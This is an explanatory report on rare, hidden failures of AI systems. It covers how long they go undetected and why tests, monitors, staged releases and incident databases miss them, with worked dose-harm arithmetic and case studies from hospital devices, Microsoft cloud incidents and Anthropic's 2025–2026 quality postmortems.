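# Rare, hidden failures of AI systems: limiting harm before anyone notices

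## What is a rare, hidden failure, and what does the delay cost?

A failure of an AI system is hidden if every installed check still reads as normal while it is happening. The system keeps running, its output looks the same as usual, and people keep acting on it. If the failure is also rare, affecting only a tiny share of cases, weeks or months can pass before anyone recognises it. The problem existed before AI in equipment such as radiotherapy units, laboratory analysers and industrial shutdown valves, and much of what engineers know about it comes from that equipment.

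In a hypothetical example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to propose drug doses in 2,000 cases a day. After a software update, the assistant proposes a harmful but plausible dose in 1 case of 5,000. For example, it might propose twice what a patient with weak kidneys should get, which is still within the range that other patients receive every day. The hospital group would see one bad dose every two and a half days, but a doctor who sees 20 of these cases a day would see one about every 250 working days, or roughly once a year.

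The hospital group is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an AI system in its own work. The provider is the company that builds the assistant or supplies it to operators. A user is anyone who uses the output directly or on whose behalf someone else uses it, so the doctor and the patient are both users. "Rare" refers to the rate per case, with no fixed threshold. A failure is rare if any one user or ward encounters it too seldom to see a pattern, even when the whole system produces several a week.

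### A crash and a wrong answer that looks right

If the update had crashed the assistant, the wards would have phoned within minutes. Pandey and Singh (2026) call such failures loud in *FailureAtlas*, a small catalogue of faults in the software that passes requests between applications and language models. A loud failure produces an error code and an alert, and engineers usually fix it within hours or days. In a silent failure, their other category, the request returns the web's standard success code and passes every health check, but its content is corrupted. Five catalogue entries cannot establish how common either kind is, but the distinction is sound and explains why ordinary monitoring of uptime, speed and error rates does not help with the dosing assistant.

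Computer engineers had terms for this well before language models. In a 2004 reference work, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis et al. separate signaled failures, which trigger a warning, from unsignaled ones. A detecting mechanism can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm when the system is working properly. In their scheme, "silent failure" means that the system delivers no output at all, which is nearly the opposite of what recent writers on AI mean by it, so this report uses "hidden" instead.

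Bajaj (2026) defines hidden failure formally in *Evaluation Blindness*. Let M be the set of measurements the operator has in place. Detectability is 1 if at least one measurement in M is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failure is hidden when the system is failing and detectability is 0. Whether a failure is hidden therefore depends on which checks are running, and adding one check can make a hidden failure visible. If nobody changes M, the expected time to detection is infinite. In practice, the failure surfaces because someone adds a monitor, a person reviews the outputs directly, or the harm becomes visible somewhere outside the monitoring.

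Bajaj also distinguishes incidental blindness, where a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, from structural blindness, where no analysis of the available signals could tell failure from normal work. With the dosing assistant, the blindness is incidental if the logs contain each patient's kidney values, because the operator could find the fault by comparing doses with kidney function. If the logs omit those values, the blindness is structural and the operator needs a new source of information.

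The International Atomic Energy Agency teaches with a radiotherapy accident of the incidental kind. Its *Equipment calibration* recounts that nobody had checked the output of a cobalt treatment unit for 22 months, and 426 patients received significant overdoses. A routine measurement would have shown the error, but the patients' symptoms revealed it instead. The responsible physicist then produced ten falsified calibration records.

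### From the start of the failure to the notice

Five moments matter in a hidden failure: when it starts, when it first harms someone, when someone recognises it, when someone contains it, and when the people affected learn of it. Containing it means repairing the system or switching to a fallback, which is a way of doing the work without the AI. The table lists these moments for the dosing assistant. The dates are again invented, and for the count we assume that every bad dose injures a patient.

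| Moment | Day | Expected number injured so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start (the update) | 0 | 0 |
| First harm | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Detection | 83 | 33 |
| Containment | 90 | 36 |
| Notice to those affected | 120 | 36 |

The 83 days up to detection are the detection delay, and the seven days from detection to containment are the response time. Together they make up the exposure window, the time from the start of a failure to the moment it can do no more harm. About three of the 36 people are injured after somebody knows the assistant is faulty, which is a reason to decide on the response beforehand.

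Real failures can take far longer to discover. CoxHealth, a hospital in Springfield, Missouri, installed a system for narrowly focused radiation treatment in 2004 and calibrated it wrongly. According to AuntMinnie's *Missouri hospital admits to radiation therapy overdoses*, 76 patients received on average about 50% more radiation than their doctors had prescribed before the hospital discovered the error in September 2009. The hospital acknowledged it publicly on 24 February 2010, five months later. The failure was not rare per treatment, but it affected only about fifteen patients a year and went undiscovered for about five years.

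### The cost of delay

The basic formula is a multiplication:

expected harm = cases per day × failure rate × share of failures that injure × days of exposure

If every failure of the dosing assistant injures someone, a window of one day leads to 2,000 × 1/5,000 × 1 × 1 = 0.4 people injured, and a window of ninety days leads to 36. The assistant is equally reliable in both cases, and only the delay differs. If one bad dose in ten caused injury, the figures would be 0.04 and 3.6, so the longer window would still lead to ninety times as many people injured.

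These figures are averages. If failures occur independently, a one-day window passes without an injury about two times in three, and a ninety-day window usually has between 24 and 48 injuries. The formula also applies only when the failure rate is constant. If the rate changes from day to day, the operator has to calculate the average for each day and add them up.

A limit on the failure rate alone would miss most of this. Bajaj proposes a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests for the most sensitive uses, such as medical triage, with critical failures counted three times. The dosing assistant produces 0.2 failures per 1,000 cases, or 0.6 after weighting, which is 60% of that limit whether it runs for a day or for three months. Bajaj's method also counts only observed failures, so the operator would record a rate of zero while the failure stayed hidden.

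Safety engineers have long used a formula similar to the harm formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which sit idle until needed and can be broken for months without any sign. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calculates the average probability that a device will not work when needed by multiplying the rate of dangerous failures by the interval between tests and dividing by two. It divides by two because a failure can begin at any point between two tests, so on average it has lasted half the interval when the next test finds it. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also uses half the interval for the period in which nobody knows that the function is lost. It counts repair time separately because operators take extra precautions once they know.

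The timing applies to AI systems, but the probability does not. HSE restricts its formula to equipment that faces a real demand no more than once a year, and a broken valve harms nobody until that demand comes. The dosing assistant faces 2,000 demands a day, so harm can build up every day the failure goes unnoticed. Medical laboratories face a more similar problem. They test their analysers with control samples at intervals. *Integrating moving average control procedures into the risk-based quality control plan*, a paper on quality control in small laboratories, points out that an error arising between two tests can go unnoticed while wrong results go out to patients.

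Suppose the hospital group ran a check every 30 days that was certain to find the fault, and needed two days to respond. The average window would be 15 + 2 = 17 days, and the expected harm would be 6.8 people. With a weekly check, the window would average 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 days and the expected harm would be 2.2 people. Assuming that a check is certain to find the fault is generous when the failure occurs in 1 case of 5,000. A check of fifty randomly chosen cases would miss it about 99 times in 100, and the window would then last through many checks.

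### Four ways a failure stays hidden

Some failures are intermittent. Pandey and Singh found one while stress-testing a service that stored the histories of many conversations. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added its own turn and wrote the whole history back, so whichever wrote last erased the other's addition. The fault appeared only under heavy simultaneous use, so an engineer who repeated a failed conversation alone would have seen nothing wrong. Every request still returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault because they happened to be measuring how consistently the model kept to its persona over a long conversation, and that measure dropped without explanation under load.

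People can read an AI system's output and miss a failure because the output looks plausible. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Bajaj observes that nothing in the lawyer's review distinguished the invented cases from real ones, since both looked like valid citations. A language model returns fluent text even when it cannot answer a query, whereas a database would return an error. The operator also can't count on users to complain. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) identified failures among 100,000 chatbot conversations, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users may have noticed and moved on, but the operator can't tell them apart from users who noticed nothing.

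When the harm from a wrong output comes long afterwards, it no longer serves as a natural warning of the error. British family doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. In April 2016 TPP, a supplier of medical record software, found errors in the way its version of the calculator took data from patients' records. David Geddes, an official responsible for primary care, wrote to doctors that scores since 2009 may have been inaccurate. The error did not arise when a doctor cleared the form and typed in the values by hand. The company put the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, judged the overall risk to these patients to be low. But a person with a falsely low score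 in 2012 might have gone without treatment and had a heart attack in 2020, and nothing about that heart attack would have pointed to the software, because some patients with a correct low score have heart attacks too.

In cases like this, the exposure window can outlast the fault. Disabling the calculator stopped new wrong scores, but the old ones remained in the records and could still mislead. The window closes for each affected patient only when a doctor corrects the score. The harm can also appear in a different place from the fault. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes chains of AI agents, programs that hand tasks to one another, in which a decline in one system shows up days later as a breakdown in another.

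Failures are hardest to see when the measuring instrument is itself wrong. CoxHealth's chief physicist used an unsuitable measuring device, called a chamber, to gauge the strength of a radiation beam over very small areas, according to the hospital's statement in Fierce Healthcare's *CoxHealth announces some BrainLAB stereotactic radiation therapy patients received increased radiation dose*. The machine then delivered the doses that its faulty calibration called for. The Southeast Missourian reported that the error came to light when a newly hired second physicist questioned the choice of tools. It had been hard to detect from the patients' condition, because many had serious tumours and a poor prognosis before treatment began.

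A test can also run correctly but check the wrong thing. SINTEF gives the example of a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector can pass even if the main openings, which gas from a real leak would have to enter, are blocked.

### Where a designer can act

A designer can intervene in four places, each corresponding to a part of the harm formula. Prevention lowers the failure rate through better training data, testing and design. Detection shortens the time until someone recognises the failure. Limits on harm reduce the number of cases exposed at any one time, or the share of failures that injure somebody, for instance by capping the dose the assistant can propose without a second opinion. Response shortens the time between recognition and containment, and includes finding the patients whose bad doses or wrong scores are still in effect.

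Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected harm. The hospital group in the example cannot know that its failure rate is 1 in 5,000, because the failure is hidden. But it does know how many patients the assistant serves, what doses it permits, how often someone checks the results and how long a shutdown takes, and it can change each of these before anything goes wrong.

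## How long do these failures stay hidden, and who finds them?

Nobody has counted the hidden failures of AI systems, because people can record a failure only after they recognise it. The available records are incident tickets at a cloud company, a collection of public cases, a survey of hospital staff, and databases of device recalls and injury reports. In the tickets and the public cases, people rather than monitors discovered a large share of the failures. Typical delays before discovery range from two hours for a server fault to a month when the measurement itself was wrong, and some failures took years to find.

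### Incident tickets at Microsoft

The largest count comes from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models as a cloud service for other companies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of tickets about generative AI services with an equal number about Microsoft's other cloud services, all taken from the company's incident system for June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, and automated monitors raised the rest. In the other services, people reported only 13.7% of incidents.

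The monitors in the AI services also raised more false alarms. Of the incidents they opened, 11.0% were false, against 3.8% in the other services. Of the AI incidents that people reported, 6.6% were false. Excluding all false alarms, the share of AI incidents that people reported rises slightly, to about 39%. Because the monitors both missed more incidents and raised more false alarms, changing their sensitivity would have improved one figure and worsened the other.

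Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Nearly half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or on preview release, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for older kinds of service. Their monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, against 74 elsewhere. One monitor in the paper opens a ticket when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. The previous section's hypothetical dosing assistant errs in 0.02% of cases, one two-hundredth of that threshold, and its bad doses would not count as failed calls anyway. If the gap exists mostly because the services are new, it should shrink as they leave preview, but this can't be checked with data that stop in February 2024.

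The 38.3% includes loud failures that had no monitor, such as error messages and slow responses that customers reported, so it doesn't measure the share of hidden failures. The category that Chen and colleagues call invalid inference is a closer match. It covers cases where the service returns a bad result without an error, or where a content filter malfunctions. These cases made up 14.5% of a smaller sample of high-severity incidents with a documented cause, and users often had to report them. In one kind of fault, a graphics processor computed wrongly and the model returned gibberish. In another, a code defect suppressed the error message from a failed deployment, so an invalid model stayed in place and answered requests. A fault like the dosing assistant's, which affects one case in thousands, would probably not appear in a sample of high-severity incidents.

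The paper doesn't report how long incidents went undetected, but it does report how long engineers took to contain them, in units that hide the real durations, as company policy required. AI incidents took 1.12 units on average and other incidents took 0.65. Engineers contained incidents faster when monitors reported them than when people did, partly because a monitor's ticket often includes diagnostic data and a link to instructions. This suggests that failures found by people last longer, because they are detected late and then contained more slowly. But the failures that monitors miss may also be harder to diagnose, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of who reported the incident.

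### Detection times in public cases

Bajaj estimates detection delays. Of the 50 incidents she collected, 36 come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. The other 14 are composites that she built from anonymised company experience and excludes from her frequency claims. In 19 of the 36 verifiable incidents (53%), which she calls silent, no alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the failure. The table shows the incidents by class, with the number of silent ones calculated from her percentages.

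| Class of failure | Verifiable incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure (servers, memory, networks) | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration (the link between model and application) | 10 | 4 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance (leaked data, invented citations) | 13 | 8 | 72 hours |
| Model drift (a shift in the model's behaviour) | 4 | 2 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation (a fault in the measurement itself) | 5 | 5 | 720 hours |

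The order is plausible, because a server that runs out of memory produces errors within seconds, while a misleading quality score produces none. In March 2023, developers who used GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although OpenAI had announced no update. Bajaj puts the delay in detection at about 168 hours, and the evidence came from developers comparing their experiences on forums. Her longest case is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, in use from 1999. Its false shortfalls led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 branch managers, because auditors accepted its output as true. Horizon was conventional software, so it is evidence about hidden failures in general rather than about AI.

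The numbers are weak. Three of the five classes contain only four or five verifiable incidents, so one more case could move a median by days. Evaluation failures are silent by definition, since an incident belongs in that class only if the measurement that should have caught it was faulty. Excluding them lowers the silent share from 53% to 45% (14 of 31 incidents). The 36 incidents are also not a random sample, because courts, regulators and journalists had already picked them out for their consequences. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval around 53% would run from about 37% to 68%.

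Bajaj also assigned the labels alone. An engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 of the incidents by class and agreed with her on every one, but he did not judge whether they were silent. She discloses that he wrote one of the papers she cites. Some labels also conflict with the paper's text. She opens the paper with the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* as a model of undetected failure, but her sample of incidents lists the case as "delayed", with detection after 48 hours. In the abstract, she describes operational failures (such as missing alerts or instructions) as 100% silent, but in the body she says this of evaluation failures and rates operational ones as delayed.

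Bajaj judges most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures to be cases of incidental rather than structural blindness, meaning that operators could have caught them with a suitable monitor. This judgement is easy in hindsight, since the right monitor is obvious once somebody has explained the failure. Her main structural example is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The code used one average for a whole text where it needed a separate value for each token, or fragment of text. Training scores looked healthy throughout, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with another laboratory's published specification. But Bajaj's own remedies include an audit of the values in question, so even this case looks structural only if the designer assumes that the usual training scores are the only available signals.

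### Hospitals and recalled devices

People working in healthcare often don't know whether they have encountered an AI failure. ECRI (2026), a patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

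The "unsure" group is as large as either of the others. That could be because many errors are hidden, or because the managers surveyed don't use the tools themselves and hear about problems second-hand. The survey counts people rather than outputs, so it gives no error rate, and nobody checked whether the outputs were wrong. ECRI does not say how it chose the respondents, and it published the figures in a press release that promoted its own reporting scheme.

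That scheme, the Problem Reporting Network, has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they see a risk. In August 2026 ECRI added a route for suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Such near misses can expose a fault before anyone is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that established high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. ECRI points out that nobody centrally tracks how often AI tools in healthcare produce wrong outputs, or how often these reach patients.

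Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product already on the market, are easier to count because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of them. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched it in November 2024 for 950 devices that use AI and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault across several devices counted several times. Diagnostic or measurement errors, the type most likely to look like normal output, accounted for 109 of the events.

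Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale. This interval is measured from clearance, so it doesn't show how long a fault went undetected. A fault may have been present from the first day or arrived with a later update. Recent devices also push the percentage up, because a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year. Lee and colleagues mention the short follow-up, and they left out software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls. When their study ended, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years, so many recognised faults had not yet been fully corrected.

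A second team, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), counted recalls differently and got a lower number. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* identified 43 recalled devices among 903. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. The team also looked for earlier signs of trouble in the FDA's database of injury and malfunction reports and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 devices, though some entries may exist under a different product name. Searching these public sources by name would therefore have given no warning of about half the recalls. Neither team recorded who first noticed each fault.

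### More reports after an AI update

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on the market for about three years when its maker, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Up to then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most of these reports alleged that the system had shown surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside a patient's head.

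Two patients who had strokes are suing. One left hospital before it was clear she had had a stroke, and her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed the surgeon did not know he was near the carotid artery. If so, the screen gave him no reason to stop. A court order keeps the records confidential, and Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the product in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any injury.

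Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year. If the later hundred cover roughly the four years to November 2025, they come to 25 a year, about nine times as many. To see why this does not establish cause, it helps to write out what determines the number of reports:

reports per year = operations per year × failures per operation × share of failures that someone reports

The FDA's count gives only the number of reports, which can rise even if the device becomes no more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year before the update and 9,000 a year afterwards. At a constant 2.7 reported problems per 1,000 operations, reports would rise from 2.7 to about 24 a year. Surgeons may also have become more willing to file reports after hearing of other cases, or the AI may have made failures more frequent. The count is consistent with any of these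 three explanations or a mixture of them.

The mechanism is also unclear from the reports. According to the maker, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a short, valid path between two points that the surgeon selects. Most of the injury reports concern the displayed position of the instruments. A fault in the AI might affect that position, but so might a fault in the tracking equipment, which was there before 2021. The two lawsuits involve the same surgeon, so they are not independent evidence about the device. To test the suspicion, an investigator would need the number of operations with and without the AI function, and logs for comparing displayed and actual positions. The rise in reports is a good reason to collect that data, but it is not enough to confirm the suspicion.

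### Why the records undercount hidden failures

A failure reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, suspects the device, knows where to report it and makes the effort to do so. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of such reports, lists the usual obstacles to reporting for medical devices in general: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in a place where reporting is not customary. The first obstacle is the greatest for hidden failures. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* concludes that the FDA's reports cannot show how common any type of event is.

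Some failures would stay hidden even if every user were diligent. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error is visible only across the whole group, but the FDA's system takes in reports one case at a time. Doctors may also stop using a tool they find unhelpful without filing a report.

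Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None of the reports gave the event's location, and 32% lacked its date, so the delay between event and report can't be calculated for those reports. Two product types, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports (63%). (The paper's text attributes more than 98% to fewer than five devices, but its table gives 82% for the four largest product types.) Some reports should not count against the device. The relatives who reported the two deaths in the data said the deaths were unrelated to the glucose meter. In another case, a human analyst's mistake made a heart scan wrongly appear normal. Such reports can inflate the count of known failures, but they provide no information about failures that nobody noticed.

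Recorded delays are too short for a similar reason. Suppose 100 failures begin on the same day, and people notice 40 of them after three days and the other 60 after three years. A researcher who collects cases after one year will find only the first 40, with a median delay of three days, while the median for all 100 is three years. Bajaj's medians could be distorted in the same way, because her list omits any failure that was still hidden when she compiled it.

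We can't tell from the published cases whether 53% is too low or too high an estimate of the proportion of failures that are silent. They leave out failures that never came to light, which lowers the estimate. But courts and newspapers deal mainly with failures that caused serious harm, and a failure is more likely to cause such harm if no alarm stopped it early, which raises the estimate. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or one that affects many people a little, should count as one incident or many.

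The number of reports therefore doesn't show which AI tools are safer. In Babic and colleagues' data, the glucose meter has 275 reports, but many were due to user mistakes, and a manufacturer may have more reports just because it is conscientious about filing them. A platform for monitoring hospital patients has only two reports, but both were for failing to send an emergency alert.

A lack of injury reports doesn't show that a system is safe. The dosing assistant injured 36 people in ninety days. Suppose that a doctor connects one injury in ten with the assistant, that half of those doctors know where to report it, and that a third of those who know file a report. All three fractions are invented. One injury in 60 then leads to a report, so the 36 injuries produce 0.6 reports on average, and there is about a 55% chance that nobody files one.

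## Why do testing and staged release miss them?

A series of tests with no failures is better evidence than an absence of injury reports, because the tester knows how many cases there were and has looked at every result. But it rules out only failures above a certain rate, which depends on the number of tests. Testing can also miss failures common enough to find. This happened in two incidents at the AI company Anthropic, where the tests differed from real use or the scores didn't show the damage.

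### What a clean test shows

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies the same formula to software such as flight controls. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. For small p, this happens when n × p is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so the tester needs about 3/p tests. By the same calculation, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the 3/n rule). A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

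So after 100 clean tests the failure rate could still be 3%. A tester needs about 375 tests to find a failure that occurs in 0.8% of cases, and about 750,000 to find one that occurs in 0.0004%, the two rates from the first Anthropic incident. Finding the hypothetical dosing assistant's error, which occurs in 1 case in 5,000, would take about 15,000 tests.

These numbers hold only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the assistant errs only for patients with weak kidneys, who make up a tenth of real patients but a hundredth of the test cases. The tester then needs 150,000 tests instead of 15,000, and if the test set contains no such patients, no number of tests will reveal the error. The tests must also be independent, because a hundred near-copies of one case reveal little more than a single test. Someone must also recognise each failure. If a reviewer spots only one bad dose in five,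 the number rises from 15,000 to 75,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a staged release, in which the operator first gives a change to a small share of users or cases. If the hospital group tried the update on 5% of its cases, the assistant would handle 100 a day and take 150 days to reach 15,000. In a one-week trial, the chance of at least one bad dose is about 13%. If doctors notice one bad dose in five, the chance that anyone notices one that week is about 3%. Even when it doesn't reveal a fault, a staged release limits how many people the fault can harm.

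### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic develops the Claude language models and offers them through its own service and through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first began on 5 August, when some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic is spread over the servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had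 at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because after one message had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go to the same one.

The second bug was a faulty setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made the model give a high probability to a token that rarely fits the context, so a Thai or Chinese word appeared in an English answer, or code contained an obvious syntax error. A reader could see such errors at once, but no automatic check covered them. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September and later added a test for unexpected characters.

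The third had a longer history. To write each token, Claude calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens and picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024 engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token even when it was set to always choose it, and they installed a workaround. The cause appeared to be a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so different steps could give different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

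But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Whether the error appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after more user reports. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

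Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. When they jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, Anthropic declared the routing bug resolved in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), and gave 4 September as the bug's last day. According to the later postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI until 16 September, so a few users remained exposed for longer than the log indicated.

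### Why the checks missed them

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations. Engineers also checked some answers by hand and deployed to a small "canary" group first. The routing bug was common enough for these methods to encounter. It misrouted 0.8% of requests, so a representative sample of about 375 would probably have included one.

One likely explanation is that the evaluations didn't follow the same path as real requests. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems" to catch errors like the misrouting. If the earlier tests bypassed the live routing, no number of them could have shown the fault. Sticky routing would also have made a large test less useful, because a few hundred messages in one conversation are far from independent.

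The evaluations could also miss the failure when it occurred, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scored only the finished task could record a success even though one step had gone wrong. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not capture what users were reporting. A later section covers how large a test must be to detect a small drop in a noisy score. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers.

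Checking answers by hand was unlikely to reveal the bug. A sample of 20 answers would include a misrouted one about 15% of the time, and the engineer would still have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been. The bug was even rarer on Vertex AI, where it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of including an affected one.

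Anthropic doesn't say what happened in the canary groups, but a small first release can't show what a fault will do after a later change elsewhere. A new load-balancing setting raised the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to 16% more than three weeks after the bug first appeared.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

About six months later, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

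The first was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. At the high setting, the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and Anthropic announced the change to users inside the program. It restored the high setting on 7 April after users said they preferred it. This was a misjudged trade-off rather than a hidden failure, since the tests had measured the loss.

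The change of 26 March did cause a hidden failure. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has access to its reasons for each edit. To save computing, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made the program delete it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

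The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition that never occurs in a test that runs without pauses. Two unrelated changes also obscured the bug. One was an experiment with message handling that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

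The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100. Anthropic added it on 16 April to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. Weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

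Some of the evidence was in users' records. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, in which the model runs a command or opens a file. She found that Claude had shifted from reading first towards editing first and its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the symptoms are close to what the three changes would produce.

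### What became of the 2025 remedies

The table gives the dates of all six changes, with the days from each change to its fix or reversal.

| Change | Start | Fix or reversal | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrouted short requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Faulty setting on TPU servers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| New token-selection code | 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 17 |
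| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In September 2025 Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, continuous evaluation on production systems, and better tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy. All three bugs that year were in the infrastructure that runs the models. In 2026 the company could confirm immediately that this infrastructure was sound. We would expect this if the first two remedies worked, although Anthropic doesn't attribute it to them.

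The new faults were in Claude Code, which evaluations of the model may not cover. Otherwise, the second incident resembled the first. Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem, and user reports with specific examples led it to the causes.

Anthropic's 2026 promises address these faults more directly. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and any change that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. Having more staff use the public version would not have been enough to catch the idle-session bug, because engineers missed it in that version too. A longer trial would help if testers leave sessions idle. A gradual release lets engineers compare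 users who have the change with users who don't, but it also produces fewer complaints, and Anthropic had trouble interpreting the complaints even when everyone had the change.

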